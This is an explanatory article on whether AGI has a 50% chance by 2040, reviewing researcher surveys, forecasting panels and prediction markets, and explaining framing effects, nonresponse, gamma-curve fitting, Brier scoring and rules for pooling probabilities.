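# Is there a 50% chance of AGI by 2040? What surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets say

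## What a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as AGI. Forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, expert panels run by research institutes, and people online who assign probabilities to dates or bet on them. Many summaries of these forecasts give about a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 or a little later.

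The best-known early source for 2040 is a survey from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term to avoid loaded words such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

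| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
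| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Only the people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, had a median of 2040. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that only the 29 most-cited authors among the respondents were leading experts in AI, and their median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom's own summary, "2040-2050", fits their data better than the single year 2040 that others quote.

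People who thought the question foolish may also have chosen not to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who hadn't responded expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

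The results also depend on how extreme answers were treated. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean for the 50% question out to 2081, four decades past the median. Respondents could also choose "never", but Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. Only seven people chose it for the 50% question, so including them would change little. For the 90% question, 28 did, about one in six, and counting them as later than any year would probably have pushed the 90% date beyond 2075. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, and did not claim to offer well-founded predictions.

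### One point on a curve

A cumulative curve, F(*t*), gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of year *t*. The curve never falls, and the year it reaches 50% is the median year. "A 50% chance by 2040" means that F(2040) = 0.5, but it doesn't determine the rest of the curve.

Ana and Ben are two invented forecasters. Ana thinks AGI needs about fifteen more years of steady work. Ben thinks current methods will either succeed within a few years or stall, and that nobody can guess how long a stall would last. He gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. He then adds 1.5 percentage points for each year from 2031 to 2040 and half a point for each year from 2041 to 2070.

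| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2070 | Most likely single year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 50% | 98% | 2040 |
| Ben | 35% | 50% | 65% | 2029 |

Ana and Ben would both name 2040 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely, so they would appear to agree in a survey that published only medians. But Ben's probability of AGI by 2030 is more than ten times Ana's, and he sees a 35% chance that it won't have arrived by 2070, while she sees a 2% chance. They would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to prepare this decade.

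The last column shows why the median year and the most likely year (the mode) can differ. Ben's most likely year is eleven years before his median because many later years, though each unlikely, together hold a lot of probability.

The Washington Post overstated a change in one forecaster's timeline by comparing his new median with his old most likely year. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. Kokotajlo's most likely year for an "intelligence explosion" was then 2027, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a member of the team. By January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects the newspaper's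 error. His median had moved by about two and a half years, a year less than the newspaper's comparison implied.

Converting a probability for a fixed year into a median year also takes guesswork. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave human-machine parity a 30% chance by 2040. The AI Futures Project translates this as "maybe" a median of around 2070, but a 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with almost any later median.

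A forecast curve also has to be updated as years pass without AGI. Suppose that in 2012 someone adopted the survey's median answers of 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. When 2022 ended without AGI, they had to drop the 10 points assigned to the early years and scale the remaining 90 up to 100. Their chance of AGI by 2040 then became 40/90, or 44%. If someone said "50% by 2040" in 2012 and still says it today, something must have raised their estimate for the remaining years.

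### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave conditional forecasts, because the question told them to assume that nothing badly disrupts science. A war or a worldwide ban on AI research would fall outside the assumption. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to put the excluded cases back in:

P(by 2040) = P(by 2040 | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(by 2040 | disruption) × P(disruption)

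Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance without a serious disruption and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a disruption has a 20% chance of happening. If asked for the chance of AGI by 2040 with no conditions attached, they should say 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 42%. Someone who thinks a serious disruption is very unlikely can ignore the difference between the conditional and unconditional forecasts.

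A stronger condition is that AGI arrives at all within some period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put the 50% year at 2050. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the assumption. With it put back, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the unconditional curve reaches 50% some years later. (The sum is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and no single expert need hold both.)

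### Existing somewhere, and being in use

A machine can exist for years before it changes much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely in products and workplaces; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. After American factories began to electrify, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right.

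The 2040 figure from 2012–13 refers to the earliest of these dates, since Müller and Bostrom asked when such a machine would "exist". The later and much larger surveys by the research group AI Impacts explicitly ask about feasibility. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The Forecasting Research Institute's panel applies a stricter test, under which AGI must be on sale for no more than five times the cost of the human labour it would replace.

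### Four thresholds under one name

Forecasts that reach the public as forecasts of "AGI" mostly use one of these thresholds:

- A bundle of tests: on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system has to meet four set conditions, one of which involves robotics.
- 90% of non-physical work tasks: for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on that share of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
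- All tasks: in the AI Impacts surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- All occupations: in the same surveys, "full automation of labor" (FAOL) means that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The dates differ widely. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of meeting the four conditions by 2033. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the 50% year was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

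Forecasts differ partly because they set different thresholds for how much work machines must be able to do, and the last few per cent seem to take the longest. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed 164 attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, asking each about several thresholds. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI systems could do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Müller and Bostrom asked about "most" professions, and later conceded that they could have specified whether this meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

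Definitions of AGI also differ in whether they include physical work. Those that do can't be met until robots are capable enough, and robotics lags behind software. 80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus conditions as too strict because they include physical work, and also as too lax because a system could meet them without being able to do most remote jobs.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines should be able to take over every occupation by about the time they beat humans at every task. Survey respondents instead put the takeover of occupations more than half a century later. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and wrote that they did not know what accounts for it. Some of it may be a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from wording alone.

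Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of 103 researchers said so in an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. The poll is small, and 22.3% is the share of respondents who said "yes", not a probability.

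Definitions are easy to confuse because surveys have used the same label for different things. In a 2012 survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human. In the AI Impacts surveys, it meant AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which was mostly drafted by language models and then checked by humans, at one point attaches the older, easier definition to the newer survey's results.

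### How to score a probability

An event's outcome doesn't settle whether the probability given to it was good. Forecasts are usually judged by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen.

The most common score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if rain comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts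 is their average. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error on "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The actual forecaster varied the probabilities and got a better score, about 0.10, by telling wet occasions from dry ones. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, since knowing the average rate is enough for it.

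The score rewards honesty for a simple algebraic reason. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*.

A forecast of exactly 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so Ana and Ben will both score 0.25 for 2040. Their scores for 2030 will differ, and those will be known ten years earlier. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, Ana's 3% forecast will score 0.001 and Ben's 35% forecast will score 0.12. If it has, she will score 0.94 and he will score 0.42.

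## Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom had 170 replies, while later surveys by AI Impacts have drawn as many as 2,778. Katja Grace has led four rounds of the group's Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She has kept the questions almost identical, so a change in the answers should mostly reflect a change in opinion. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, a 50% chance by 2061. In December 2024 the 50% year was 2042.

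Grace's team invites people by publication record. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and collected about 21,800 names. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. In a pilot, payment had raised the response rate substantially. The team received 2,778 responses, or 15%.

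AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 among authors from the same six venues and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Some respondents in each round answered about HLMI and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

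| Round | Venues | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts first published that year, and later corrections to its code and data moved it to 2060.)

The survey's respondents may not have given any of these years themselves. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

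The individual curves behind the average differ widely. The uncertainty band around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 only because more people replied; their views had not converged. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### The fall after 2022

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the next fourteen months it moved another five years earlier.

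The 2023 survey invited a broader group, which might have produced the drop without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this and found that the researchers in the 2023 sample who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, the average after trimming extreme answers was 12.5 years earlier than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

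Forecasts for narrow tasks hardly moved, though. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 questions about such tasks, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average the 50% date came one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 it came later. These dates had less room to fall, because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about a decade. But the change was also proportionally smaller, at about a tenth, compared with about a third for the 13-year drop from the 37 years that respondents had expected in 2022.

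Forecasts for individual occupations also changed unevenly. The predicted date for automating truck drivers did not change, while the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about difficult intellectual work but not about driving, which would make sense if they were reacting to language models, though they were not asked why.

### Two other surveys from the same period

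Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and reported a 50% chance of AGI by 2060 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave almost the same year. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes Zhang's survey as a follow-up to the 2016 round that reworded or altered many of the questions. Zhang and her co-author Allan Dafoe had also both worked on the 2016 survey.

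In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, the median answers correspond to a 50% chance of machines that can do 90% of paid human tasks by 2043, and 99% by 2068. Whether the survey supports a date close to 2040 therefore depends on which threshold counts as AGI.

Three teams surveyed AI researchers between 2016 and 2022, and each survey's estimate for near-total automation fell in the 2060s. This agreement was weak evidence that the estimate was right, because the researchers were all drawing on the same public record of AI progress. When that record changed in 2023, the estimate moved by more than a decade.

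### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Grace's team puts each timing question in two forms and assigns respondents to one of them at random. In the fixed-probability form, people give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year form, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last figure is 50 years. The 40 was a slip in the first survey, and the team has kept it so that rounds stay comparable.)

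In 2023, respondents who named the year by which a given probability would be reached put the 50% point at 2040, 17 years away. Those who named the probability for a given year put it at 2057, 34 years away. Someone with settled views would give consistent answers in both formats. For example, a person who sees an even chance within 17 years must put the chance within 20 years at 50% or higher.

A difference that large between two random halves of 1,714 people can't plausibly be due to chance, and the fixed-year form had already produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so this is a framing effect. It is large enough to make quoting a single date difficult. In 2023, the wording of the question moved the date by 17 years, nearly as much as the 19 years that the headline date moved over eight years of AI progress, from the first round to the fourth.

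The published estimate of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which form is more accurate, so equal weighting is reasonable, but other weightings could give any year from 2040 to 2057.

Anchoring, the tendency to lean towards numbers already in view, is one possible explanation for the difference between the two forms. Respondents who see "10, 20 and 40 years" may take these as the sensible range and save their high probabilities for the last. Respondents asked to name a year for a 90% chance may choose one they can still picture, which would pull their 50% year closer. The survey used only two forms, so its results can't separate these explanations from others.

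The framing effect makes the level of researchers' expectations hard to pin down, but it matters less for the trend. In 2022, the two forms of the question combined gave a 50% date 37 years away. In 2023, even the form with the later result gave a date 34 years away. The expected wait had therefore shortened by more than the one year that had passed, whichever form Grace's team used in 2023.

### Tasks and occupations

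The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is even larger. It was 56 years in the latest round and has never been smaller. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing between them, and their own data allow a rough test of each.

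One is that only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, bans and collapses. For this to explain the gap, they would need to expect a great deal of disruption. The FAOL curve for 2023 reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so in 2047 it stood at around 15%, against 50% for HLMI. Suppose that a disruption would rule out full automation by 2047 altogether, the assumption most generous to this explanation. Then

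15% = 50% × P(no disruption)

which makes the chance of no disruption 30%. The typical respondent would have to see a 70% chance of a catastrophe big enough to halt AI for decades. Nothing else in the survey suggests that AI researchers are so gloomy, and 68.3% of them thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

Physical work is another possible reason for the later FAOL dates, but respondents' answers to an earlier question suggest that they were mostly not worried about a shortage of good robots. "Occupation" may bring plumbers to mind, while "task" suggests something on a screen. Just before the FAOL question, though, respondents had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts and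 media (39). Healthcare involves plenty of handwork, but none of the five categories is a manual trade.

Respondents may also have thought the FAOL question was about when firms will actually replace their workers. Both questions include an instruction to consider only feasibility, but people skim, and the word "occupation" suggests employment. This misreading would explain the whole 2023 gap only if adoption took about seven decades, far longer than American factories took to benefit from electricity.

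The order of the questions fits the evidence better as an explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they have named as one of the last to be automated. They therefore have a very hard case in mind when they reach "all occupations". People asked about HLMI ("every task") get no such prompt and may picture an ordinary task. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for the hard occupation moved earlier by about 32 years and the date for FAOL by about 38, while the date for HLMI moved by 12.5. The FAOL answers seem to follow the hard case, but this is weak evidence because the intervals around the first two figures are very wide (5 to 59 years and 13 to 62). A proper test would ask some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier questions.

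Even if question order explains why the FAOL dates are later than the HLMI dates, the FAOL dates may be the better estimate. Full automation requires automating the last occupation, so respondents should think about that occupation when answering. In that case, the HLMI dates are too early because respondents never looked for the hardest task. It is equally possible that thinking about one vivid example made the FAOL dates too late. Headlines usually report the HLMI figure, but the survey gives no reason to think it is the better of the two.

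### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of those whom Grace's team reached did not reply, and in 2024 about 90% did not. The combined forecast is an average of individual curves, so it is easy to see how much their silence could matter. If a share *r* of the researchers reply, then

F(everyone) = *r* × F(replied) + (1 − *r*) × F(silent)

In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers invited replied, and they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047. If the others would have given it 30% on average, the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30 = 33%. A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased, but it means that the figure for everyone depends heavily on the unknown views of people who didn't reply.

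The usual suspicion is that researchers who don't respond are less excited about AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the published dates too early. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results on an online forum, where one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

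AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods answers concerns about the response rate fairly well. A rate of 15% is normal for a mailing of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and the rest answer 96% of those they see, excluding questions about themselves and a few optional ones. Most people who didn't respond therefore never saw the questions, so the questions can't have put them off. They may still have recognised the organisers, because the invitation gives their names and mentions their earlier surveys.

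The sample also had too few enthusiasts to skew the result much. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them were certain it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the combined figure for that year only from 50% to 46%.

One of AI Impacts' best checks is less helpful for dates than for risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that worried respondents don't account for the survey's risk figures, but a researcher can be unworried and still expect HLMI soon.

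Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but this matters little for dates because citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so restoring this group's full share would bring the average date forward, but by less than a year even if half of all invitees belonged to it (0.5 × 0.16 × 11).

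The shortage of researchers from companies is harder to correct. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely as average to respond in 2023. The most advanced AI companies have also been publishing less at the six venues, so many of their staff are never invited. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably underrepresents them. These people see unreleased systems and know what their employers plan to build next. They also work for firms that gain from high expectations, and some chose the job because they already believed AGI was near. Including them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but it's less clear that the date would be more accurate.

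The latest answers date from December 2024, before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, and were already 21 months old when they were published. Over the two previous 14-month gaps between surveys, the forecast date moved earlier by 13 years and then by five. A new survey might well move it earlier again, but the past results don't show by how much, and the date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022 despite six years of progress.

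Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not give reliable forecasts. Researchers know how AI systems work but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, have no known skill at forecasting. Their answers vary so much that most must be far wrong. An average can be more accurate than the individual answers if their errors cancel out, but shared errors, such as those caused by a question's wording, do not cancel.

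### A small poll from October 2026

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, using a looser definition of AGI. According to Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These groups add up to 66%, so the median respondent expects AGI by 2031 at the latest. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought today's methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% expected AGI within five years, at least 18% of the sample must expect it that soon and also think it needs a breakthrough. They are forecasting a discovery, which is harder to justify than forecasting that a trend will continue.

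The poll is weak evidence. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Contributing to a preprint was enough to qualify, which is much easier than publishing a paper at one of AI Impacts' six venues. Respondents also chose a time range without giving probabilities, so someone 51% confident that AGI will arrive in the next five years counts the same as someone who is certain.

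The gap between 2031 and AI Impacts' 2042 doesn't measure how much researchers have changed their minds since 2024, because the surveys also differ in their definitions, samples and question formats.

### The chance by 2040

AI Impacts' respondents do not give a single probability for 2040, but a simple assumption turns their 50% years into one. Suppose that HLMI or FAOL has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If the 50% point lies *m* years after the survey and 2040 lies *n* years after it, the chance by 2040 is

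F(2040) = 1 − 2^(−*n*/*m*)

The assumption is crude, but it matches the early part of the 2023 curves well. It implies an 11% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. Grace and colleagues report 10% for both.

| Round and question | 50% year | Approximate chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, HLMI, respondents who named years | 2040 | 50% |
| 2023, HLMI, respondents who named probabilities | 2057 | 29% |
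| 2023, HLMI, both combined | 2047 | 39% |
| 2023, FAOL, both combined | 2116 | 12% |
| 2024, HLMI, both combined | 2042 | 46% |
| 2024, FAOL, both combined | 2098 | 14% |

The 2023 respondents who named years for HLMI gave it a 50% chance by 2040. The 2024 result for HLMI, which combines both forms of the question, is close to that. All the HLMI forecasts are conditional on nothing badly disrupting science, so an unconditional forecast would give a somewhat lower probability.

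Grace and colleagues average the results from the two forms of the question because they can't tell which form is better. They report the results for "tasks" and "occupations" separately, although they can't tell which of those is better either. Someone who thinks HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event could average those results too, which would give about a 30% chance by 2040 based on the 2024 answers.

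## How survey answers become one curve

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had no question about 2040, and its headline year of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from a calculation. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three year-and-probability pairs from each respondent, then took the mean probability for each year. Some other reasonable methods of fitting and averaging give quite different chances for 2040.

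### Three points and a gamma curve

Before fitting any curves, the team threw out about 8% of the 17,793 sets of answers. Many were incomplete. In 555 of them, the probability fell as the years went on, which is impossible because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Some people wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the team changed "2033" to 10. It changed "never" to 100,000,000 years, and a different huge number would have given the same results.

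The team needs a curve for each person because the raw answers can't be compared directly. Half the respondents named years for set probabilities, while the other half gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063. Each round of the survey also asks about different calendar years. The curves let the team read off everyone's probability for the same year, including 2040.

Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, a family that statisticians often use for waiting times. The probability that the wait ends at around *t* years is proportional to

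*t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

and the cumulative curve F(*t*) adds this up from zero to *t*. The scale, *θ*, stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape, *k*, determines how the risk changes over time. If *k* is 1, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening in each new year. Above 1 that chance rises with time, and below 1 it falls.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, *k* and *θ*, so it can generally match two points but not three. Changing *θ* multiplies the years until each date by the same factor, so the ratio between the years until the 50% date and the 10% date depends only on *k*. Choosing *k* to match that ratio also fixes the ratio between the 90% and 50% dates, which may not match the respondent's answers.

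A gamma curve often fits survey answers closely. The median answers for HLMI in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, and a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 gives 5, 20 and 53. But someone who thinks HLMI will come fairly soon unless the field is entirely on the wrong track might answer 3, 20 and 150 years. No gamma curve fits all three of those points, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the best fit.

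Grace and colleagues choose the curve with the smallest squared error. If *p* is the respondent's probability at each point and *q* is the curve's, this is the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points. Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

−Σ [*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

The two measures can rank the same curves in opposite orders. Both of the curves below pass exactly through the imaginary respondent's 50% point.

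| | Within 3 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Curve A (*k* = 1) | 9.9% | 50% | 99.4% | 0.0089 | 1.54 |
| Curve B (*k* = 0.5) | 20.6% | 50% | 93.5% | 0.0125 | 1.39 |

(Lower is better for both. A perfect fit would have a log loss of 1.34, not zero.)

Curve A has the smaller squared error because it matches two points almost exactly and misses the third by only nine percentage points. But the respondent gave a 1 in 10 chance that HLMI would still not exist after 150 years, and Curve A gives about 1 in 180. Log loss penalises that gap heavily because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Curve B misses both outer points, but by smaller ratios.

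Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three answers, minimising squared error tended to produce a curve that matched two and missed the third. The worst miss was always at the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

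He also tried replacing the gamma curves with "flexible distributions" that pass through all three points. These come from a commercial tool he developed. He has published the fitted curves but not the full method.

Neither change made much difference to the average curve, nor did using several other standard families of curves. Adamczewski writes that he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason is probably that the answers are averaged in percentage points. Turning someone's 90% into 100% is an enormous change in odds, but it adds only ten points to that person's answer. If it happens to 15% of respondents, the average rises by 1.5 points. His criticism of squared error is right about individual respondents but hardly affects the headline result.

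Another defect of the gamma curve is that it always rises to 100% eventually, whatever loss function is used to fit it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that this misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. The distortion is greatest far in the future, so it matters less for the 2040 probability than for the year in which the curve reaches 90%.

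### Three ways to pool probabilities

Once every respondent has a curve, each has a probability for 2040, and someone must combine them. Call the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Three pooling rules are in common use:

- Arithmetic mean: add the probabilities and divide by their number, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- Median: put the probabilities in order and take the middle one.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, and take the *n*th root. Then turn the result back into a probability with *o* / (1 + *o*).

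Suppose that three researchers give HLMI by 2040 chances of 5%, 50% and 90%. The mean is 48% and the median is 50%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/19, 1 and 9, which multiply to 0.474, and the cube root of that is 0.78. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.78 / 1.78, or 44%, which is fairly close to the other two results.

Now suppose that the first researcher is more sceptical.

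| Rule | 5%, 50%, 90% | 0.5%, 50%, 90% | 0%, 50%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 44% | 26% | 0% |

If one person lowers their answer from 5% to 0.5%, the mean barely changes and the median stays the same. But if the answers are combined using the geometric mean of odds, the group's probability falls from 44% to 26%.

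The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the researchers is right and nobody knows which. If the three are equally likely to be right, the chance of HLMI by 2040 is exactly the mean of their probabilities. Averaging also limits how much one overconfident person can distort the result, but it flattens the curve. If ten people are each sure of a different decade, their average rises slowly over a century, even though each person's own curve rises within a single decade.

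The median protects even better against careless or extreme answers, because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. This is a weakness when the extreme answers are well founded, or when opinions split into two groups. If 51 people say 1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 1%, but if two people switched from 1% to 90%, the median would be 90%. Answers to the survey's question on full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, split this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

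The geometric mean of odds is the right choice if extreme answers carry real information. Someone who says 0.5% is claiming to know a good deal more than someone who says 5%, and using this rule means accepting that claim. Another advantage is that if a breakthrough doubles every researcher's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true when averaging the probabilities.

AI researchers may not choose their small probabilities carefully. In its FAQ on the survey, AI Impacts discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities say "5%" when they mean something far smaller. If respondents can't reliably tell 5% from 0.5%, a rule that lets that difference move the result by 18 points is a poor way to combine their answers.

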